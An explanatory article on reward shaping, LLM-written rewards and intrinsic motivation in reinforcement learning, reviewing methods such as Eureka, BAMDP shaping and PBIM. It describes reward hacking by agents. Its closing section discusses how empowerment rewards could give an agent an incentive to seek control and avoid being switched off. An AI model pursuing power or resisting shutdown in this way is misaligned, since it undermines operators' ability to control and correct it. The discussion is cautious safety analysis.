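Suppose a policy has two parameters, one for its tendency to gather resources and one for its tendency to attack. Increasing the first by one unit would raise the true return by 0.1, and increasing the second by one unit would raise it by 0.5. If a larger reward for gathering increases only the first parameter, and a larger reward for hits increases only the second by the same amount, the algorithm will raise the reward for hits five times as fast. If a reward for retreating makes the agent attack less, it lowers the true return, so the algorithm will reduce that reward and may turn it into a penalty, which the Capture the Flag system could not do.

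The calculation needs some true reward. If the agent has never won, no change in the policy appears to affect the true return, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing which rewards to raise. It also considers only the next policy update, while the benefit of a reward for exploring may come much later. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, credit Zheng and colleagues with extending the approach to the agent's lifetime return and showing that a learned reward could capture knowledge about long-term exploration.

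Hu and colleagues started from a shaping term that a person had already written. Their system learns how much to trust it in each situation:

total reward = true reward + z × shaping term

where z depends on the state and the action. In their tests on balancing and simulated movement tasks, it learned to ignore harmful shaping terms and sometimes reversed them to make them useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues instead kept a list of events, as in Capture the Flag, and learned weights that pushed the policy in the same direction as the true reward. Both methods still began with human suggestions about what might matter.

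All these outer processes use the true objective to evaluate the internal reward. *Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020) claimed human-level play on Atari games without using the score in training. Its agent was rewarded for controlling things in the game, directly or through other objects, so the method is closer to empowerment than to a learned reward. "Human level" meant scores generally comparable to those of professional human players. This benchmark has the same limits as the one Agent57 passed.

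### Rewards written as code

Language models can propose which events to reward as well as how much weight to give each one. Eureka, published in 2024, gives a language model a description of a task and asks it to write several reward functions in code. The system trains an agent on each function, picks the one whose agent did best, and asks the model to improve it.

Motif, published the same year by Martin Klissarov and colleagues, used a language model to compare pairs of text descriptions of situations in the dungeon game NetHack. A second model learned a reward from the language model's preferences. An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

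*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends Eureka's search. The language model proposes 16 rewards per round, with separate instructions for inventing new ones, stabilising the current best and combining good ones. The system keeps the five best rewards from all rounds, while Eureka refers back only to the previous round. The table compares the two on six simulated robot tasks. A score of 0 means the agent performs as well as one rewarded only for success, and 1 means it performs as well as one trained with the reward that the task's designers wrote. The figures for individual tasks are calculated from the paper's raw results.

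| Task | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anymal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quadcopter | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Allegro hand | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Franka cabinet | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Shadow hand | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The cabinet task accounts for much of the advantage over human rewards. Without it, the averages fall to 1.1 for Eureka and 1.4 for R2E. The machine-written rewards also benefited from a search that trained agents on many candidate rewards and chose among them using the same measure reported in the results. The human rewards were supplied with the tasks, and a person who could test 16 versions per round might also have improved on them.

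People wrote the measure that guides the search, such as forward speed for the walking robot. If that measure is wrong, the system will select rewards that produce the wrong behaviour. These tasks also have no opponent, so the results provide little evidence about beating skilled players.

### How written rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined rewards that a language model wrote for games from MiniGrid, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar also used. The most common failures were:

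- **Reward flooding.** The agent can keep collecting extra rewards without finishing the task. This would happen if the code paid for every step the agent held a key, not just for picking it up.
- **Misunderstanding the game's interface.** The code misinterprets an action or a piece of information that the game provides.

More rarely, the rewards were too small to guide the agent. Rewards from the model's first attempt could be worse than no shaping. In one lava game, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% with rewards from a single request to the model. In a small key-and-door game, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time without shaping and 85% with those rewards.

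The researchers then had the model revise its code after short training runs. If an agent had a high shaped reward but succeeded less than 20% of the time, the system sent the model a warning that the agent might be collecting rewards without making progress. In a larger key-and-door game, agents succeeded 97.6% of the time with revised rewards, compared with 2.3% without shaping. In another game, revision raised the success rate from 31.2% to 86.7%.

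Much of this improvement may have come from general advice rather than from diagnosing a particular reward. Giving the model a fixed list of possible failures recovered much of the gain. The researchers also compared first attempts with revised rewards, with the same advice for both, across three language models and two games. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Generating a small population of rewards, with four requests and the same amount of training, was also competitive.

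Success depended far more on which reward was generated than on chance in training. In the larger key-and-door game, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards, compared with 0.3 between training runs. A spread that wide means that most rewards worked either nearly every time or almost never. It therefore makes sense to test several rewards and discard the failures, provided each test takes little compute.

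### Potentials from pictures

A badly written reward does less damage if the system uses it as a potential. Müller and Kudenko's method, mentioned earlier for its changing potentials, shows a vision-language model two images from the task and a short description of the goal. The model says which image is closer to the goal, and a second network learns a score for each image from many such comparisons. If two images have scores a and b, the network predicts that the model will prefer the first with probability

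eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Two images with scores of 1 and 0 give a probability of 0.73. The system then converts each score into a potential between 0 and 0.9, which is about 0.66 for the first image and 0.45 for the second. With γ = 0.99, moving from the second situation to the first adds about 0.20 to the reward.

An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used scores of this kind directly as the reward, so a mistaken preference could make the wrong behaviour optimal. Potentials avoid this risk, so Müller and Kudenko could use smaller, less accurate models, and asking for new comparisons throughout training takes less computation. Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents learned more slowly with a potential than with no shaping, so Müller and Kudenko's argument that errors only reduce the gain in learning speed is too optimistic for limited training.

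Another advantage of Müller and Kudenko's image comparison is that it needs only images and a description of the goal. A reward written as code needs the game to provide facts such as the player's position or whether the player has a key, and Motif's approach needs someone to turn each situation into text.

### Where the expertise comes from

Language models can suggest rewarding a key before any agent has reached the door. They have probably learned this from human writing about keys, doors and games, so the reward still contains human expertise, but from many unknown writers rather than a designer who knows the particular game. Such rewards should work best in games that resemble what people have written about. Researchers could test this by changing a game so that keys do nothing and stones open doors, without describing the change in the language model's prompt. If the rewards then became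 much worse, their earlier success must have depended on familiar associations.

Knowledge from text is also a poor substitute for knowing how a game responds to actions. Müller and Kudenko describe a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues in which language models reasoned unreliably about how environments work. Learning rewards from the models' preferences worked best, but it could still encourage unwanted behaviour.

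The people running the system add their own knowledge. In the MiniGrid experiments, they told the language model which facts the game provided and warned it about common mistakes in reward design. The success of the fixed list of warnings suggests that this advice was an important part of the method.

An outer process can also find reward settings that neither its designers nor a language model suggested. In Capture the Flag, people decided that picking up a flag was good and losing one was bad, but the agents' results determined how the balance between rewards changed during training.

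## Whether intrinsic rewards can replace hand-designed ones

Learned and machine-written rewards still rely on people to name the events that matter, or on human writing that a language model has learned from. Intrinsic rewards seem to avoid this, since the formula for a novelty bonus mentions no keys, gold or towers. The argument for using them instead of shaping terms has four premises:

1. Shaping puts human expertise into the agent.
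2. This is a defect, because the expertise applies to only one game, may limit how well the agent can play, and gives it rewards to hack.
3. Intrinsic rewards don't contain human expertise.
4. Intrinsic rewards are enough for an agent to reach top play.

The curiosity-driven network that controlled both paddles in Pong prolonged rallies instead of winning them, which is a good reason not to replace the reward for winning with an intrinsic one. It is more plausible to keep the outcome reward and replace only the shaping terms.

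### Who holds each premise

Few people, if any, defend the whole argument. People who design shaped rewards accept that those rewards contain expertise, and OpenAI's team said this about its own reward.

The best-known case against built-in expertise is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have worked best in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He also warns that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He was writing about AI research in general, so using the essay against reward shaping extends his argument.

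Researchers who study intrinsic rewards usually claim that these rewards are general, but not that they can be designed without expertise. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes most intrinsic rewards as independent of any particular domain. Burda and colleagues came closest to showing that intrinsic rewards are enough. Their curious agents usually outscored random play without seeing the score, a standard far below top play.

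Sutton's later work on reward doesn't clearly favour intrinsic rewards either. *Reward is enough* (2021), which he wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, proposes that intelligence and its abilities serve to maximise reward. One example is a squirrel that tries to eat as much food as possible. On this view, the squirrel could learn to explore because exploring leads to food, without a separate reward for curiosity.

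In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards grounded in the environment instead of in human judgements made beforehand. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to *The Bitter Lesson*. A grounded reward can measure success at a task. For example, the critical blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* describes a health agent that observes whether a user's sleep has improved. The equivalent in a game is the result, so the essay supports outcome rewards at least as much as curiosity. The blog post objects that an account built around reward leaves out what people learn from each other through language.

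### Whether expertise limits the agent

Sutton's argument is strongest for agents meant to play many games. OpenAI's weights for gold and towers are useless in Go, and someone would have to write a new list of rewards for every game. But this matters little to a team that only wants a strong agent for a single game.

The argument also depends on how much computation is available. Sutton says that if computation were constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A team with a fixed budget is roughly in that position. The Generals.io experiments fit this reasoning, since the shaped agents' lead shrank with more training. But the agent that later topped the rankings learned from results alone, without a curiosity bonus. If growing computation makes shaping unnecessary, it may make curiosity bonuses unnecessary too.

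*A Better Lesson*, Brooks's reply to Sutton, describes Sutton's view as a preference for learning networks and massive computing power over specialised structures. But people have to design the learning networks too, and even the Generals.io agent relied on its designers' choice of inputs and practice games.

The complaints about limited play and hacking apply only to some kinds of shaping. Potential-based terms leave the best policy unchanged, so they can't make a hack optimal, although they can slow learning. A designer who replaces them with an ordinary novelty bonus loses that guarantee. In Pong, for example, adding a novelty bonus made a single-policy agent lose games that it otherwise won.

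### Curiosity as shaping over knowledge

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) shows that intrinsic rewards and shaping fit in one framework. This challenges the claim that intrinsic rewards contain no expertise, which assumes that they are fundamentally different from shaping.

Ordinary shaping depends on the state of the game, but a novelty bonus also depends on the agent's past visits, because it shrinks each time the agent returns to the same square. Lidayan and colleagues therefore enlarge the state to include the agent's whole history of situations, actions and rewards. The first and hundredth visits to a square are then different states, so the bonus depends only on the state. This enlarged model is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP.

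In this model, the policy uses everything the agent has experienced to choose the next action, so the policy is itself the learning algorithm. The best learning algorithm collects the most reward on average across the games the agent might face, including reward collected while it is still learning.

The value of an enlarged state has two parts:

- **The value of opportunity** is what the agent's current situation would be worth if it had learned nothing.
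- **The value of information** is how much more the situation is worth because of what the agent has learned.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes, and the agent can open only one. An agent that doesn't know which box holds the prize expects to win 0.5, while an agent that saw the prize go into the left box expects to win 1. The 0.5 that the first agent expects is the opportunity value, and the extra 0.5 that the second agent expects because of what it saw is the information value. Watching television static would lengthen the agent's history but add no information value, because it wouldn't help the agent find the prize.

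Lidayan and colleagues use these two values to classify added rewards. Rewards for novelty, prediction error and information gain point the agent towards useful information, while rewards for approaching a goal or keeping a ball point it towards good opportunities. Both kinds compensate for an agent's poor estimates and fail when they don't match what is valuable.

Whether intrinsic rewards match hand-designed ones depends on the game. One intrinsic reward encourages the agent to avoid surprises, which makes sense where unpredictable places are dangerous. In a safe environment, it can lead the agent to stare at a wall instead of exploring. Choosing between this reward and a curiosity reward therefore requires some belief about how dangerous the game is.

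Under the framework's enlarged definition of a state, any reward calculated from experience counts as shaping almost automatically. This doesn't prove that a novelty bonus contains as much expertise as OpenAI's list of weights. Assuming that new things are worth seeing is still very different from deciding that a tower is worth at least 375 gold. But the difference is one of degree, so the premise holds only in the weaker form that intrinsic rewards contain less knowledge of the particular game.

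### When a reward for knowledge is safe

Lidayan and colleagues extend the 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping to the enlarged states. An added reward is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged only if it has the form

F = γΦ(history now) − Φ(history one step ago)

For any other form, there is some setting where the added reward makes a worse learning algorithm look best.

The researchers tested this by having an outer process train agents to play a game with two slot machines. One machine paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the agent had ten pulls to find and use the better one. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever machine paid out first. With this potential, agents learned sooner to stop switching machines and still reached the best strategy. When the researchers used the same count directly as a reward, agents stayed with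 the first machine that paid out, even when it was the worse one.

This theorem compares learning algorithms over their whole lifetimes, but in ordinary training the designer usually cares about the agent's final policy. A second theorem shows that if the potential has an upper limit and never falls, then after enough training the best policy under the added reward will be nearly as good as the true best policy.

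An experiment with 100 levers shows how this works. One lever paid 10 and the others paid nothing. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, and γ was 0.9. After k different levers, the shaping rewards are

- for a new lever: 0.9(k + 1) − k
- for one the agent has already tried: 0.9k − k

An untried lever always earns 0.9 more shaping reward than one the agent has already tried. Once the agent has tried all 100 levers, they all earn the same shaping reward, so it no longer affects the agent's choice. Agents with this shaping reward tried more levers than agents without it, and still learned to pull the right one every time.

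The researchers also tried a bonus for variety in the last ten pulls. Agents kept switching between the lever that gave the reward and the others, because the bonus never ran out. The Generals.io agent had a much milder incentive of this type, a small bonus for keeping its policy varied. Lidayan and colleagues classify such bonuses as signals of information value and warn that designers have to balance the size of these bonuses against the task reward.

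Their largest experiment used Mountain Car, in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on a hill. The car must first drive up the opposite slope to build momentum. It loses 1 point per step, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. The researchers trained ten agents with each of three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

| How the researchers used distance | Result |
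|---|---|
| Directly as a reward | Agents learned to avoid the flag so that they could keep collecting the bonus |
| As an ordinary potential | The best policy stayed the same, but learning was no faster |
| As a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training | Agents learned to reach the flag sooner |

The ordinary potential may have failed because the agent loses the reward it gained whenever the car rolls down, and the car must roll down to build momentum. The greatest distance reached so far never decreases, so the agent loses little by rolling back.

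The successful bonus rewards the agent for learning to do something new, but it relies on expertise. The researchers knew that moving away from the bottom of the valley would help and built this into the reward.

Lidayan and colleagues also propose a safer version of curiosity. One potential would measure how badly a fixed model predicts the current situation, and another would measure the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of examples. Neither potential would keep rising while the agent watched static, so the agent couldn't keep earning rewards that way.

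### Paying back the bonus

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler method that works with most existing bonuses, called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent collects its bonuses as usual, and PBIM subtracts them all on the last step of the game.

Suppose a game has three steps and γ = 0.9. The agent earns novelty bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps. Because the repayment comes later, it has to be larger to have the same discounted value:

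- repayment on the last step: 1/0.9² + 0.5/0.9 ≈ 1.79
- its value at the start: 0.9² × 1.79 ≈ 1.45
- value of the bonuses at the start: 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45

The bonuses therefore add nothing to a game's total return. They can still encourage exploration, because the agent receives them immediately and takes longer to learn about the later penalties that cancel them.

A large penalty at the end can make the agent wrongly treat the last places it visits as bad, and these may include the goal. In a second version, Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each reward. Novel situations then earn a positive amount and familiar ones a negative amount, so the repayment at the end averages about zero.

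They tested both versions in DoorKey, a MiniGrid game in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The ordinary bonus was α/n on the n-th visit to a state within a game. The table shows how many training steps the agents needed and the average length of their games after training.

| Setting | Repaid bonus, average subtracted | Ordinary bonus | No bonus |
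|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 1.67 million; 36.4 steps | 1.46 million; 37.3 steps | 2.95 million; 35.9 steps |
| α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | 1.67 million; 51.8 steps | 2.88 million; 60.5 steps | Did not learn |
| α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | 1.26 million; 51.2 steps | 6.07 million; 62.0 steps | Did not learn |

Taking the bonuses back made learning faster and the final policy more efficient when the bonuses were larger, but it slowed learning when the bonus was smallest. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easier setting, the agent may discover that it will lose its bonuses before it has learned to solve the game, and so start ignoring them too soon.

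The simpler version of the method, which doesn't subtract the average, failed in both harder settings. The comparisons also appear to use one training run per entry, so they show differences between particular agents more clearly than between methods.

The bonus itself depended on human choices. The designers counted two situations as the same state if the agent was in the same position and had the key in both or neither, ignoring which way it was facing and whether the door was open. Every square therefore counted as new again once the agent got the key, which built useful knowledge about this game into the bonus.

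In a second test, agents had to walk along a cliff to a goal. Over ten runs, agents with an RND novelty bonus became distracted and didn't reach the goal. Agents whose bonus was later taken back, with the average subtracted, did as well as those without a bonus. Exploration wasn't needed in this game, so the test shows only that taking the bonus back prevented harm. On a cliff 50 squares long, agents whose bonus was taken back got higher returns than those without a bonus, but none learned a stable route.

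### What repayment costs in exploration

These games are much easier to explore than Montezuma's Revenge, where intrinsic rewards have been most useful. Forbes and colleagues tested there several ways to keep the RND bonus from changing which policy is best. They tried repaying the bonus at the end, repaying it after a fixed delay, and gradually reducing it to zero with the PIES method. None did better than the ordinary RND bonus, so this protection did not help agents find a better policy.

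The length of the game may be one reason. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step game requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last step to cancel it. The two amounts have the same discounted value, but such a large number could make training unstable. A shorter delay keeps penalties small but also gives the agent less time to benefit from the bonus. With no delay, the bonus and the penalty cancel immediately.

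Lidayan and colleagues' more basic objection is that the repayment assigns no value to the agent's discoveries once the game ends, even though they are still useful in the next game. An agent that finds a new room in Montezuma's Revenge has learned something valuable even if it dies there. Lidayan and colleagues' own potentials can carry this value from one game to the next.

Forbes and colleagues responded to the failure in Montezuma's Revenge with ADOPS, which adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best. Suppose an action is worth 0.3 less than the best action for winning the game but leads to 0.5 more intrinsic reward. ADOPS reduces its bonus by slightly more than 0.2, so the action stays just behind. If the action led to only 0.2 more intrinsic reward, ADOPS would leave the bonus alone. The agent can therefore keep some intrinsic reward for its choices throughout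 training, while potential-based methods cancel it.

Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS beat the ordinary RND bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. However, its exact guarantee requires the true value of each action under optimal play. During training, the method has only the agent's estimates of these values, which are least reliable in the parts of the game the agent hasn't explored.

Other parts of the training system can also break a guarantee. Bahrpeyma includes reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training, among the practices that affect whether guarantees still hold. If the system rescales a bonus and the later deduction meant to offset it by different amounts, the two no longer cancel.

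### Shaping that is meant to change the best policy

All these repairs assume that the original reward expresses everything the designers want, which isn't always true. GT Sophy's etiquette penalties, for example, were meant to change which policy was best. A novelty bonus couldn't replace them, because it would reward a new kind of collision as readily as a new way to overtake.

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, give a formal account of this kind of shaping. A designer specifies how often each possible outcome should ideally happen, and the agent loses reward when its action leads to a different pattern:

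shaped reward = task reward − β × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p contains the probabilities of the outcomes that follow the action, and q contains the designer's preferred probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from q:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over outcomes of p × ln(p/q)

It is zero when the two match and becomes large when the action often leads to outcomes that the designer wants to be rare.

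In one example, there are two outcomes, and the designer wants the first to happen three-quarters of the time. One action produces exactly this mix but earns no task reward, so its total is 0. The other earns 1 but always leads to the second outcome. Its divergence from the desired mix is ln 4, or about 1.39, so its total is 1 − 1.39β. When the weight β is above about 0.72, the agent gives up the task reward to satisfy the preference.

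Wu and colleagues also limit how much task reward the agent can lose. If C is the largest possible divergence, the loss in return is at most

βC/(1 − γ)

If the best action in every state beats all the others by more than this amount, the best policy doesn't change. A designer could use the limit to choose a weight, but it can be too loose to help. In the experiment, β was 0.01 and C was about 6.9. If γ were 0.99, the limit would also be about 6.9, several times the reward for winning the game.

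That experiment used DoorKey, where agents with the penalty succeeded 98% of the time after two million training steps, compared with 90.5% for agents without it. Each figure averages only three runs, and Wu and colleagues call the result descriptive.

The result is also weak evidence of the formula's value. The system calculated p from the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, so in practice the agent received a penalty that grew with distance. The penalty was above zero even at the goal, which gave the agent a reason to finish quickly. Either effect could explain the result. Wu and colleagues have planned a comparison with a simple distance penalty, a constant penalty per step and potential-based shaping, but have not yet reported results.

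*IncentRL* therefore describes the trade-off clearly but provides little evidence that its method is better than simpler ones. The argument for deliberate shaping doesn't depend on that experiment, because removing expertise that is part of the goal would produce a different agent from the one the designers wanted.

### Whether intrinsic rewards are enough

No agent has yet reached the top level of a competitive game by using intrinsic rewards in place of shaping. OpenAI Five and GT Sophy beat champions using hand-designed rewards, and the Generals.io agent did so without shaping or curiosity. In Capture the Flag, the agents' internal rewards came from events that people had chosen.

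Agent57 is the strongest success for intrinsic rewards, but it also learned from the game score, and curiosity seems to have been necessary in only a few games. The human benchmark it passed also did not measure top human play.

Intrinsic rewards might still be able to replace hand-designed ones, since designers of the champion-level agents rarely tested curiosity as an alternative. A fair test would compare three versions of the same agent on a game such as Dota 2, one trained with an outcome reward alone, one with shaping, and one with a novelty bonus. Each version would need equal computation and tuning, and training would have to run long enough to show whether early differences last.

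Curiosity rewards may help less in self-play, because an improving opponent keeps creating new situations and exploiting poor play. They are more promising in single-player games where rewards take many steps to reach. Even in those games, the agent must eventually stop seeking novelty and concentrate on winning, and a designer has to decide how it makes that switch.

### Safety on both sides

Replacing shaping terms with a novelty bonus would remove some opportunities for reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat kept circling because the same targets gave it the same points every time. A bonus that falls with each visit would make circling less rewarding, though the boat might then seek another unhelpful source of novelty. An agent that has never been rewarded for gold also has less incentive to collect it for its own sake.

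The disadvantage is that designers have less control over what the agent pursues. Curiosity bonuses have attracted agents to television static and moving skulls, which nobody chose as goals. Forbes and colleagues also mention a programmer who trained a curious agent to play Pokémon and ran into the noisy-TV problem because of the game's visually noisy bushes.

Designers can read a list of shaping weights before training and change one that looks wrong. A novelty bonus is harder to predict, because it depends on how a neural network represents the game and what the agent has already seen. An agent trained with shaping weights may still learn to pursue something other than what its reward describes, but the list at least shows which events training will encourage, and designers can add a penalty for behaviour they want to prevent.

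Rewards for influence raise a different concern, because an agent that maximises its empowerment has a reason to gain control even when its task does not require it. Forbes and colleagues cite a proof by Alexander Turner and others that policies that keep options open tend to earn more across possible environments and rewards. This helps explain why empowerment is useful as a general bonus, but it also suggests a danger, because the same control would also help an agent pursue harmful goals.

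Seeking empowerment may only mean staying out of corners in a maze, but it could conflict with human control in a less restricted setting. An agent has zero empowerment once its operators switch it off, just as a dead player does. If the agent can foresee this, the reward gives it an incentive to avoid being switched off. This follows from the formula and is not evidence that trained game agents behave this way, but designers would need to consider it before using such a reward outside a game.

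The repayment method can't be relied on to remove this incentive. Its proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions, and Forbes and colleagues say most empowerment rewards break this assumption. A designer could instead use an estimate of empowerment as a potential, if the estimate depended only on the current situation. The agent would then earn a reward for gaining options and lose it when it gave them up or the game ended. It would have no lasting incentive to seek influence for its own sake, but it could still seek influence that helped it win.
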